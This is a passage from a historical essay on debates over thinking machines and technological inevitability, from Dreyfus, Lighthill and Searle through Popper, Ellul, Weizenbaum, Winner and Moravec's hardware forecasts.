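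Darrach's article also contains two arguments about what people would do once such machines existed. He quotes Minsky as saying the Russians were only three years behind, so America would be at their mercy if it switched its system off. This is Cade's argument from rivalry, applied to keeping a machine running instead of building one. Ross Quillian, who studied computer memory, says that if people and machines came into conflict, he would be loyal to intelligent life, in whatever medium it arose. If Darrach quoted him accurately, this is an early statement of successionism, the view that machine succession would be good, or at least that people shouldn't resist it.

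### Dreyfus on context

A missed date doesn't show that a machine is impossible, since the forecasters may have been too early. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that they had also misunderstood what they were trying to build. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Through Stuart, RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI work of Simon and his colleague Allen Newell (Brey 2001).

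Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) describes how AI research repeatedly succeeded quickly on simple tasks and then stalled. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but no program could yet reliably choose the right word from its context. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program. Researchers called their early results progress towards the ultimate goal, which Dreyfus compared to the first man to climb a tree claiming progress towards a flight to the Moon.

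For the comparison to hold, he had to show that the hard tasks differed in kind from the easy ones. One of his examples was betting on horses. A program could weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than the average gambler. But a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and nobody can list every such fact in advance. The program would never finish checking everything that might be relevant, but if it worked from a fixed list, it would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Adding rules for picking out the relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because the program then needs more rules for when to apply those.

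Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem by keeping a great deal at the edge of their awareness until something stands out. A chess player notices that a rook looks weak, and only then starts to calculate. People understand language in a similar way, leaving each word a little vague until they need to settle its meaning. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which depends in turn on the meanings of the other words, so a program that must settle all the others first can't start.

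He therefore expected further progress where the rules are explicit and the possibilities manageable, as in logic and draughts, but little in chess and none in everyday language. He accepted that a device like the brain might do what the brain does, since the brain obeys the laws of physics, but he thought this would take computers "of an entirely different sort". He expanded the report into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which put more emphasis on the body. He argued there that people can tell what matters in a situation partly because they have bodies and needs.

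### Papert's reply

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously. Their ally Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote the angriest reply. In between the insults, Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, makes several good points:

- Dreyfus took the failure of one method as evidence that every method would fail.
- He ignored the size of computers. Even if existing machines were too weak for a task, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it.
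- He held machines to a standard that people don't meet. Gamblers overlook quarrelling jockeys too, so a program needs only to overlook them less often.

Papert also arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program beat Dreyfus soundly. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That was true of the sentence, but he had also written that the limit of what programs could do might be near.

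The point about gamblers shows that the racing example does not prove impossibility. That leaves Dreyfus's empirical claim that programs made of hand-written rules will cope badly with context, and he was right about this for decades. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Papert's flat statement that "there is no stagnation" looks worse given what happened in the 1970s.

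The methods that eventually handled context came from a different tradition. The philosopher Dreyfus and his brother later wrote about two rival schools of AI. One manipulated symbols by logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Today's language models belong to the second school and learn from enormous amounts of text what nobody managed to write down as rules. By late 2026, anyone can ask one whether a jockey's quarrel might affect a race and get a sensible answer.

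In the teaching slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisits the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation and judges that neural networks now outperform people in three of them: game playing, translation and pattern recognition. The exception was problem solving, but that judgment became harder to defend in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Papert's answer about the gamblers also applies if Dreyfus's defenders object that such systems still make mistakes few people would make.

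Dreyfus was right about the limits of rules, but wrong that researchers needed a different sort of computer. They needed a different sort of program, running on digital machines vastly more powerful than those of 1965. Papert was right that size mattered, though size alone did little for programs made of hand-written rules.

None of this shows that Simon was right but early. The success of language models refutes the claim that machines cannot do this, but it doesn't prove that they were bound to, since people still had to choose to do the work. Dreyfus's own comparison, reaching the Moon, illustrates the difference. The 1969 landing refuted everyone who had called such a flight impossible, but it happened because an American president asked for it and Congress paid. NASA later cancelled the last three landings it had planned.

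### The Lighthill report

Much of the funding for AI in Britain depended on the opinion of James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. He reviewed the field for the Science Research Council, a public body that funded university research. In his 1973 report, he divided AI into three parts. He saw some value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, although both had delivered less than people had hoped. He was harshest about the third part, building general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two.

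Lighthill's main technical reason was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. Papert had suggested that a player has about 30 legal moves in an average chess position and 7 in draughts. Looking six moves ahead then means examining about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess, and looking two moves further multiplies the chess figure by 900. A method that works on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one.

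The government used the report as its basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities, according to one of the histories Muehlhauser cites. Some work continued. Donald Michie, who had led the FREDDY robot project at Edinburgh, kept his chair of machine intelligence there until 1985, according to the author's note in his *On Machine Intelligence* (1986). But the government's decision had plainly slowed research in one of the countries most active in it.

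In 1981 Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Alvey report led the British government to reverse its decision and restore the funding. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. That forecast was about right, which suggests that the appearance of a threat from a rival is enough to start a race.

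This case refutes the idea that AI research advances at its own pace whatever governments do, but it also shows how rivalry can undo one country's restraint, so both sides of the argument about inevitability can use it. It is limited evidence for either side, because Britain cut the funding when it believed the research was failing. A government that expected the research to succeed, and feared the result, would have a stronger reason to stop but also more to lose if a rival carried on.

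Funders also cut support for neural networks to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 proving that simple versions had serious limits. This was the approach that eventually worked, and more money in the 1970s might have brought that success forward, though perhaps not by much, because the computers of the time were far too small for anything like a modern language model.

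### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle raised a different doubt, arguing that running a program can't by itself amount to understanding, however well the machine performs. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes out the characters it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the conversation. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that it needn't understand them either.

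The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say he would then contain a second system that did understand, and philosophers have never settled the matter. Searle thought that brains are machines that think, and he left open whether something made of other materials might have the same powers, provided it did more than run a program. This is narrower than the view Fisher and Severini attribute to him, that features of biology may make any non-biological intelligence impossible.

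Machine succession doesn't depend on who is right about whether machines can understand, because a machine could take over every powerful position on Earth without understanding anything, as long as it acted effectively. Good and Wiener had both been concerned with what machines would do. In the Chinese room thought experiment, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a company that wants Chinese letters answered could replace its staff with the room. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can’t*, described the common belief that a computer which seems to think is only producing a superficial imitation of intelligence, but such a computer can still win at chess.

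Searle's argument matters more for whether succession would be desirable. If he was right and the successors were only running programs, they might keep libraries and laboratories operating with nobody left who understood the results. George Eliot and Good had both imagined something similar.

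## 1967 to 1977: critics of the idea that technology decides history

Even if Dreyfus and Lighthill were wrong and the machines could work, people might still choose not to build them. Several writers in the 1960s and 1970s asked whether people can change the course of technology, though most were more concerned with factories, weapons and bureaucracies than with thinking machines. Those who doubted that this course was fixed already had a general argument from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) dealt with much broader predictions about history.

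### Popper on prophecy

Popper's target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its future course. He had Marxism chiefly in mind. His preface sets out the refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
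4. So there can be no science of history that predicts events as physics does.
5. Historicism aims at such a science, and therefore fails.

The argument depends on its second step. Popper defended that step by saying that people can't know today what they will only learn tomorrow. He conceded that this wasn't a proof and said he had worked out a formal one elsewhere. According to his description, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, the proof shows that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, even Good's ultraintelligent machine couldn't forecast its own discoveries.

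*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day, but he couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

The second step proves less than it seems to, because, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects, Popper has made it true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, nobody can have it now, but people can still predict roughly what will be discovered. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a television set. Similarly, Good didn't need to know how an ultraintelligent machine would work to predict that somebody would build one.

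He couldn't know how hard the unsolved part would be. Simon's twenty-year prediction failed for this reason, as did most of the others. Popper's argument therefore counts against anyone who claims to be certain, but much less against Good's "more probable than not". The philosopher Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, complained that he often couldn't tell who had held the theories Popper was attacking. The history of machine succession includes at least one person who held such a theory, Henry Adams, who called his curve a law and used it to predict when thought would reach its limit.

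Adams mistook a trend for a law, an error that Popper discussed at length. In Popper's example of a law, every thread of a certain kind breaks under more than one pound, so if somebody hangs two pounds on such a thread, it will break. The prediction needs both the law and the facts about this thread. A trend is only a record of what has happened in one place over one period, and it continues only while the conditions behind it last. Popper called the belief in trends that need no such conditions "the central mistake of historicism", in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*. His remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. For example, Marx had observed that the means of production accumulate, but Popper hardly expected this to continue in a country whose population was falling fast.

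According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper blamed technical progress, among other trends, for inspiring historicism. His remedy, imagining conditions under which a trend would stop, works well here. Computers improve as long as customers pay for better ones, investors pay for factories, and engineers find ways to shrink the parts, and we can easily imagine any of these stopping. Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* later accused Ray Kurzweil of historicism, objecting to the presentation of his predictions as science but not to the predictions themselves.

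Popper did not object to conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts that one thing will happen if another does. He thought most scientific predictions take this form. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, so they know that the conditions will hold. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper could therefore have accepted "if research continues, people will build superhuman machines" as a legitimate forecast, whether or not he believed it. The competition argument is meant to make that forecast unconditional, and Popper's five steps do not refute it.

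A prediction about people can also change what they do. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and repair it before the revolution came. The Erewhonians likewise destroyed their machines after reading the treatise on them.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner thought there was more to determinism than this. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the essay he headed with Marx's line about the hand-mill, Heilbroner argued that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". A society can't reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence:

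- Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if they were all working along one frontier.
- Technology makes few leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700.
- Scientists are willing to say in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, though they can't give a timetable.

Heilbroner thought these points made the idea plausible without proving it, and he added two reasons why inventions should come in order. People can't apply knowledge they don't have, and they can't build machines whose parts their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in ancient times, but a useful steam engine needed large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston. Heilbroner described Charles Babbage's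 calculating machine as "born too soon".

Simultaneous discovery is the best of this evidence. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so stopping Bell would hardly have prevented its invention. One researcher who refuses to work on thinking machines probably makes just as little difference. But simultaneous discovery doesn't show what would happen if everyone refused, or if all the funders stopped paying. Heilbroner also quotes a sociologist who had counted 21 basically different means of flying, which looks more like the result of many people badly wanting to fly than of technology following a single path.

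Even if technologies can only be developed in a fixed order, a society may never develop the later ones. Heilbroner accepted this, since he limited his claim to societies that want to develop such technology. He also thought that rewards and policy affect which technologies they develop. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and then in England, but failed to catch on in either country because there was little government or market interest. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

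He was just as careful about how machines affect society. He recommended a "soft determinism", in which the state of technology strongly shapes how people organise production but doesn't settle their politics. He wrote that computers would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he couldn't say whether they would bring capitalists or commissars. The Frailest Thing treats the essay as representative of the lawlike determinism that Bimber later defined. That label fits Heilbroner's grand avenue much better than these qualifications.

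Heilbroner ended by explaining why technology feels like an outside force. In a market economy, nobody decides that a new machine should spread. Firms adopt it because it is profitable, and everyone else has to adapt. He concluded that determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which technical change had been unleashed but the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. Though a determinist himself, he thought it would remain a problem only until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

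### Ellul and Mumford

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, had much less hope of control. His book *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. Its subject is what he called technique, all the methods that people work out rationally and judge by efficiency. Examples range from the assembly line to bookkeeping, propaganda and the training of athletes.

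Ellul held that technique had become self-augmenting, growing with hardly any decisive choice by anyone. New methods make others possible, often in distant fields, as the petrol engine did for aircraft. They also cause problems that people solve with still more methods. Cars cause traffic jams, for instance, so cities hire traffic engineers, who in time want computers to run the lights. Thousands of people make small improvements, and hardly any of them could slow the overall growth by refusing. Ellul thought that once one method is measurably more efficient than the others, the engineer who picks it is only accepting the result of a measurement. He inferred that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and tends to accelerate.

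Ellul's account is persuasive about why progress feels automatic, but it depends on people continuing to put efficiency first, and they don't always do so. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003. Ellul might have answered, correctly, that technique as a whole went on growing. But if no abandoned technology counts against his claim, it is hard to say what would. In his foreword to the American edition, he wrote that three things could change the course he described: a general war, enough people becoming aware of the threat and asserting their freedom, or intervention by God. At least one of these depends on what people choose, so his forecast was conditional.

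The American historian Lewis Mumford argued that technological systems depend on people's willingness to take part in them. In the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he described the organised workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids as the first great machine, and called it a megamachine. Force helped to keep it running, but so did a myth that it was irresistible and would benefit anyone who didn't oppose it. He thought modern societies had built another megamachine, which kept people in it mainly by giving them more and more goods, provided they asked for nothing the system couldn't supply. Mumford regarded this as a bribe that people could refuse. The second volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, ends with the claim that the gates of the technocratic prison will open as soon as people choose to walk out.

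That volume also discusses Butler's letter of 1863, which Mumford read as a serious warning apart from its closing call to destroy every machine. The letter suits his case well, since Butler calls people who can't destroy their machines "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. Mumford saw acquiescence as the weak point of the whole arrangement because people could stop acquiescing.

Mumford made refusal sound too easy, though. A single person who gives up driving in a suburb without buses can't get to work, and the suburb stays as it is. Many people would have to refuse together, each trusting the others to do the same. A firm that gives up a profitable machine has the same difficulty if its competitors keep theirs. Consent explains a good deal about why people accept such systems, but some who consent would rather refuse and can't bear the consequences of doing so alone.

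### Weizenbaum on "can" and "ought"

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT professor who corresponded with Mumford, brought these ideas into computer science. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed as questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum and led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

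Most of the dispute over Dreyfus had been about what computers could do, but Weizenbaum thought it more important to ask what people ought to have them do. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that some tasks should be off limits to computers whether or not computers can perform them. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quotes his own statement from the book that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He also thought it wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers would never be able to do something.

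Joseph Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some matters, because it would learn about the world without living a human life. He concluded that computers shouldn't take over work that calls for respect, understanding or love between people. His main example was therapy. He believed that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, and that this harm would be unacceptable even if the symptoms went away. He also opposed projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, unless they met a need that people couldn't meet another way. His example was speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was funding and which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping.

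In his best-known sentence on inevitability, Weizenbaum called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He argued that people who truly believe a technology must come no longer feel responsible for helping to bring it about. He insisted that somebody always makes the decisions. In one of his examples, summarised in University of St Andrews lecture slides on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam didn't feel able to oppose it on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

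He also attacked the common argument that the computer had arrived just in time to save institutions that could no longer cope with their paperwork. In his view, they might have reformed themselves or found other ways to manage. Because they adopted computers instead, they grew into organisations that couldn't run without them, and people then took this dependence as evidence that the institutions had needed computers all along.

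None of this shows that the belief in inevitability is false. A belief that relieves guilt can still be true, as when a doctor tells a family that nothing could have saved the patient. But Weizenbaum gave a reason to distrust the belief when it excuses the work of the people who hold it. It is a poor excuse even if it is true, just as a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang could have found another driver. His charge is weaker against someone who joins a project in the hope of making it safer, believing it will go ahead anyway. That person has accepted a responsibility, but still needs evidence that the project will go ahead anyway.

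### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, was furious about Weizenbaum's book. In an early draft of his review, he wrote that Weizenbaum was using computers to support the claim of Mumford, Ellul and the historian Theodore Roszak that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong (McCarthy, 1976). He also linked the book to the politics of the "new left". Weizenbaum replied that this was "argument by irrelevant political association". He said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, including science, is enough.

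McCarthy (1976) responded two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He withdrew the phrase about the new left, at least until he could put it more clearly, and admitted that he had overstated how much of people's knowledge comes from science. His other objections were better. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not doing any. He thought that a treatment that damages the patient as a person doesn't cure him, so the objection to machine therapy would apply only to therapy that failed. He also denied that a different life makes understanding impossible, on the grounds that people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world much like everyone else's.

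That last example is weaker than it looks, because deafblind people share human bodies, needs and families, and a computer has none of these. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since Weizenbaum's rules gave clear answers for his own examples but not for much else. The geneticist Lederberg (1976) made a related point in a review he sent to McCarthy. He wrote that speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words, and he didn't share Weizenbaum's confidence about which inventions were dangerous. Both effects have since appeared. Phones take dictation, and Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency was turning intercepted speech into searchable text.

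Lederberg also saw determinism in Weizenbaum's own book, which treats the movement of black Americans to the cities as the direct result of the mechanical cotton-picker. Lederberg found this much too simple. The migration was in fact well under way before the machine came into wide use. Buchanan (1976) was more favorable in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, and thought that even readers who already knew about computers could benefit from the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

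McCarthy's reply doesn't claim that anything was inevitable. He worried that the "technology assessment movement", which wanted officials to examine new technologies before they spread, was seeking the power to approve or forbid scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. That worry makes sense only if somebody could stop AI research. He and Weizenbaum both assumed that somebody could, though they disagreed about who should decide.

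He also asked Weizenbaum to explain his position on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The question was pointed because biologists had recently paused some of this research. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they knew more about the risks, and laboratories complied. The pause lasted less than a year, until scientists at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could go ahead. The episode is good evidence that competing researchers can hold back for a while, but not that they would give up a valuable technology for good.

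### Winner on losing control without a law

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many people felt that technology was out of control if no law of history was driving it. He took the feeling seriously but did not accept Ellul's conclusion. He thought people could lose control of technology through a long series of their own choices.

Part of his explanation is drift, in which unintended side effects accumulate and nobody can answer for the result. Another part is that a technology works only if people arrange other things to suit it. An electric grid needs fuel, trained staff, rights of way and paying customers, and once hospitals and water pumps depend on it, nobody can seriously propose switching it off.

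Winner's most original idea was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. A large organisation built around a technology will look for new missions that use it, try to influence its regulators, and encourage the public to want what the organisation supplies. After reaching the Moon, NASA had to find something to do with its rockets and engineers, and the space shuttle kept many of the engineers employed. This process doesn't require machines to have goals of their own. The people involved may all be sensible, and most are just doing their jobs.

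Machines could come to run a society in this way without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a bank lets a program recommend loans, then lets it approve the small ones, and then dismisses the staff who used to check its decisions. Ten years later, nobody at the bank can assess loans by hand, and its rivals are in the same position. The bank could have chosen differently at each step, but undoing all the steps at once would now be very expensive. As with Hughes's technological momentum, early decisions matter more than late ones.

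Winner explained how people lose control of technologies, but not how often, and he gave no way to tell beforehand which technologies this will happen with. He also didn't explain why organisations that notice the danger don't stop. The political scientist Allan Dafoe later proposed that competition weeds out groups that decline a useful technology. Winner suggested an experiment he called epistemological Luddism, after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. People would disconnect a technology for a time to learn what they had come to depend on it for, then decide which of those dependences to keep.

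## 1976 to 1999: Moravec on evolution and computing power

In 1976, the year Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Hans Moravec was a graduate student in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, programming a cart to steer around obstacles. His program processed images from a television camera and needed several minutes of computing for each one. He decided that AI was progressing slowly mainly because computers were slow. He then estimated how much faster they would have to be to match a brain, and when people could afford computers that fast.

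Moravec used animals to estimate how much computing power intelligence needs, and the falling price of electronics to estimate when machines would have it. Earlier writers had each used only half of this argument. Butler and Clarke argued from evolution but couldn't measure the machines' progress, and Adams extrapolated a curve of accelerating growth but didn't apply it to thinking machines.

### The drafts of 1976 to 1978

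Moravec set out the idea in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) and in a less technical version that summer, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He pointed out that octopuses and apes both became intelligent, although their last common ancestor was something like a hydra, with only a simple net of nerves. Crows also became intelligent separately. If intelligence evolved several times by trial and error, he argued, engineers ought to be able to produce it too. He compared AI with early aviation, in which designers struggled with weak steam engines, and said that with enough power even a roof shingle will fly.

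To measure the shortfall, he assumed the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second. He calculated that this made it about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. But the price of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, and he expected it to fall faster still as computers went into cars and washing machines. He therefore predicted that a million dollars would buy a machine equal to a human in about ten years, and that fifteen years after that, such a machine would cost about as much as a pocket calculator.

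Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, added a timetable based on evolution. About 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, and similar periods separated worms from simple vertebrates and simple vertebrates from humans. Technology had gone from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980. Each step was taking about thirty years instead of the 300 million that evolution had needed, so he expected "truly smart machines by 2010".

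This is a weak way to estimate a date, because Moravec chose which inventions matched which animals, and other choices would have given other dates. The octopus also doesn't show that human intelligence is easy to reach, since only one species has ever built a computer.

McCarthy read the first draft within weeks and doubted its conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that even a billion times the existing computing power might not be enough with the current ideas, while existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. He also proposed a test based on Moravec's own figures, which implied that a PDP-10 should be able to do everything human vision does to a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so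 if speed was all he lacked, he should already have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, though very slowly.

A millionfold increase in computing power would not have been enough for Moravec to build AI, because nobody knew what program to run. But his experience with the cart suggested that faster computers would help people look for one, by letting them try many more ideas. To find out whether a change to the cart's program helped, he had to process dozens of pictures, which took hours, and some of his best ideas would have taken weeks to test. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

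### From the retina to the brain

Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he ran a mobile robot laboratory, and kept revising his estimate. He gave the fullest version in a paper of 1998. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did similar work:

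1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions, or a billion a second. That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. Matching the brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

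The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec had also earlier given different totals, a million MIPS in 1976 and 10 million in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

Moravec thought computer chess supported his new figure for the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess. This was a thirtieth of Moravec's figure, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that share of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the share Kasparov used, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison could hardly have counted against the figure.

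To predict when cheap machines would match the brain, Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. He expected the largest supercomputers to reach that speed within a decade, but he didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available inexpensively. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s.

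The result depends much more on the doubling time than on the brain estimate. AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, and reaching the brain estimate of 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. If that estimate is ten times too low, computers need only 3.3 more doublings.

| Doubling time | If the brain needs 100 million MIPS | If it needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2019 |
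| 18 months | 2024 | 2029 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2040 |

Even a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would delay the date by only 15 years at the middle rate. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth can therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still roughly right about the decade, provided the growth continues. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s fits a doubling time of 18 months better than the 12 months he thought computers had reached, so he either allowed a margin for error or didn't make this calculation.

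He did discuss whether the growth would last, which Popper had accused believers in trends of never doing. In the mid-1970s engineers had published detailed reasons why chips were about to stop shrinking, and progress had then sped up. When similar articles appeared in 1996, Moravec answered that solutions were already waiting in research laboratories and that companies would pay to develop them, because "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way". That is a good reason to expect chips to improve, but only while people want to buy them. (Ray Kurzweil later turned the same curve into a general law.)

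### The hardware arrived, and then the software

In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. It does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Moravec had forecast this speed at this price 27 years earlier, and most forecasts about AI have been less accurate.

The match is imperfect because a graphics card reaches that speed only on work that it can split into many similar pieces, and because it has far too little memory by Moravec's standard. He thought computers would go on having about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, as brains seemed to, so a machine equal to a human would need 100 million megabytes. The card has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of that amount.

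But hardware alone didn't produce a thinking machine. Supercomputers passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005, and nobody had a program that could make one hold a conversation. Moravec would have said that AI researchers couldn't get enough time on such machines. He also blamed limited access to computing power for the failures of the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary computers improved a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups had to share the money.

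The economist Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, asked whether this meant that progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer. If it did, the few researchers with much better computers should have been far ahead. Moravec could point to chess, where computer companies had lent their best machines for the publicity. But chess was a special case, because programmers had known since the 1950s that looking further ahead would make a program play better, and they had no similar method for getting a program to understand a sentence.

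The approach that eventually worked, training large neural networks, also took far more computing power. In recollections published on the blog New Savanna (2026), a vision researcher describes spending months at Oxford designing clever structures for his networks. In early 2021 a simple system beat them all because it used vastly more computing power in training. He was shocked, and later discovered that Moravec had made the general argument in 1976.

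Moravec also foresaw how people would produce such programs. In 1998 he predicted that large computers at the factory would learn from huge sets of examples and that the makers would copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. Companies now make language models in much this way. He was less accurate about the method. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he listed neural networks among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s and expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics.

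His calculation also left out the computation needed to find the program. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 20 trillion trillion operations to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. At the speed Moravec gave for a human brain, that would have taken more than 6,000 years. So the price of a machine as fast as a brain is little help in predicting when anyone will have a mind to run on it.

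### The robots

In 1991 Moravec outlined a generation of robots for each decade. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999) he matched each generation with an animal and a computing speed.

| Decade | What the robot can do | Comparable brain |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Follow fixed programs for chores | Lizard, 5,000 MIPS |
| 2010–2020 | Learn from success and failure | Mouse, 100,000 MIPS |
| 2020–2030 | Rehearse a task in simulation first | Monkey, 5 million MIPS |
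| 2030–2040 | Reason and generalise | Human, 100 million MIPS |

Moravec illustrated the differences between generations of robots with the example of a robot making beef Stroganoff. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow on a kitchen cabinet every time it chops the meat, and its owner has to ask the manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation robot gradually learns to use the other arm. A third-generation robot simulates the whole job many times beforehand, so it learns to avoid the cabinet before it starts to cook. Moravec thought machines could replace people "in every essential task" from about 2050.

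The robots are well behind this schedule. Moravec correctly predicted that small vacuum cleaners would be the first mass market, and that they would learn their way around a home and empty themselves at a dock. He later became chief scientist of Seegrid, which makes industrial robots that steer by vision, much as he had planned in 1999, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*. But the all-purpose household robot he predicted for 2010 didn't arrive. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid helper, and it planned to have human operators remotely guide the machine through chores it hadn't learned.

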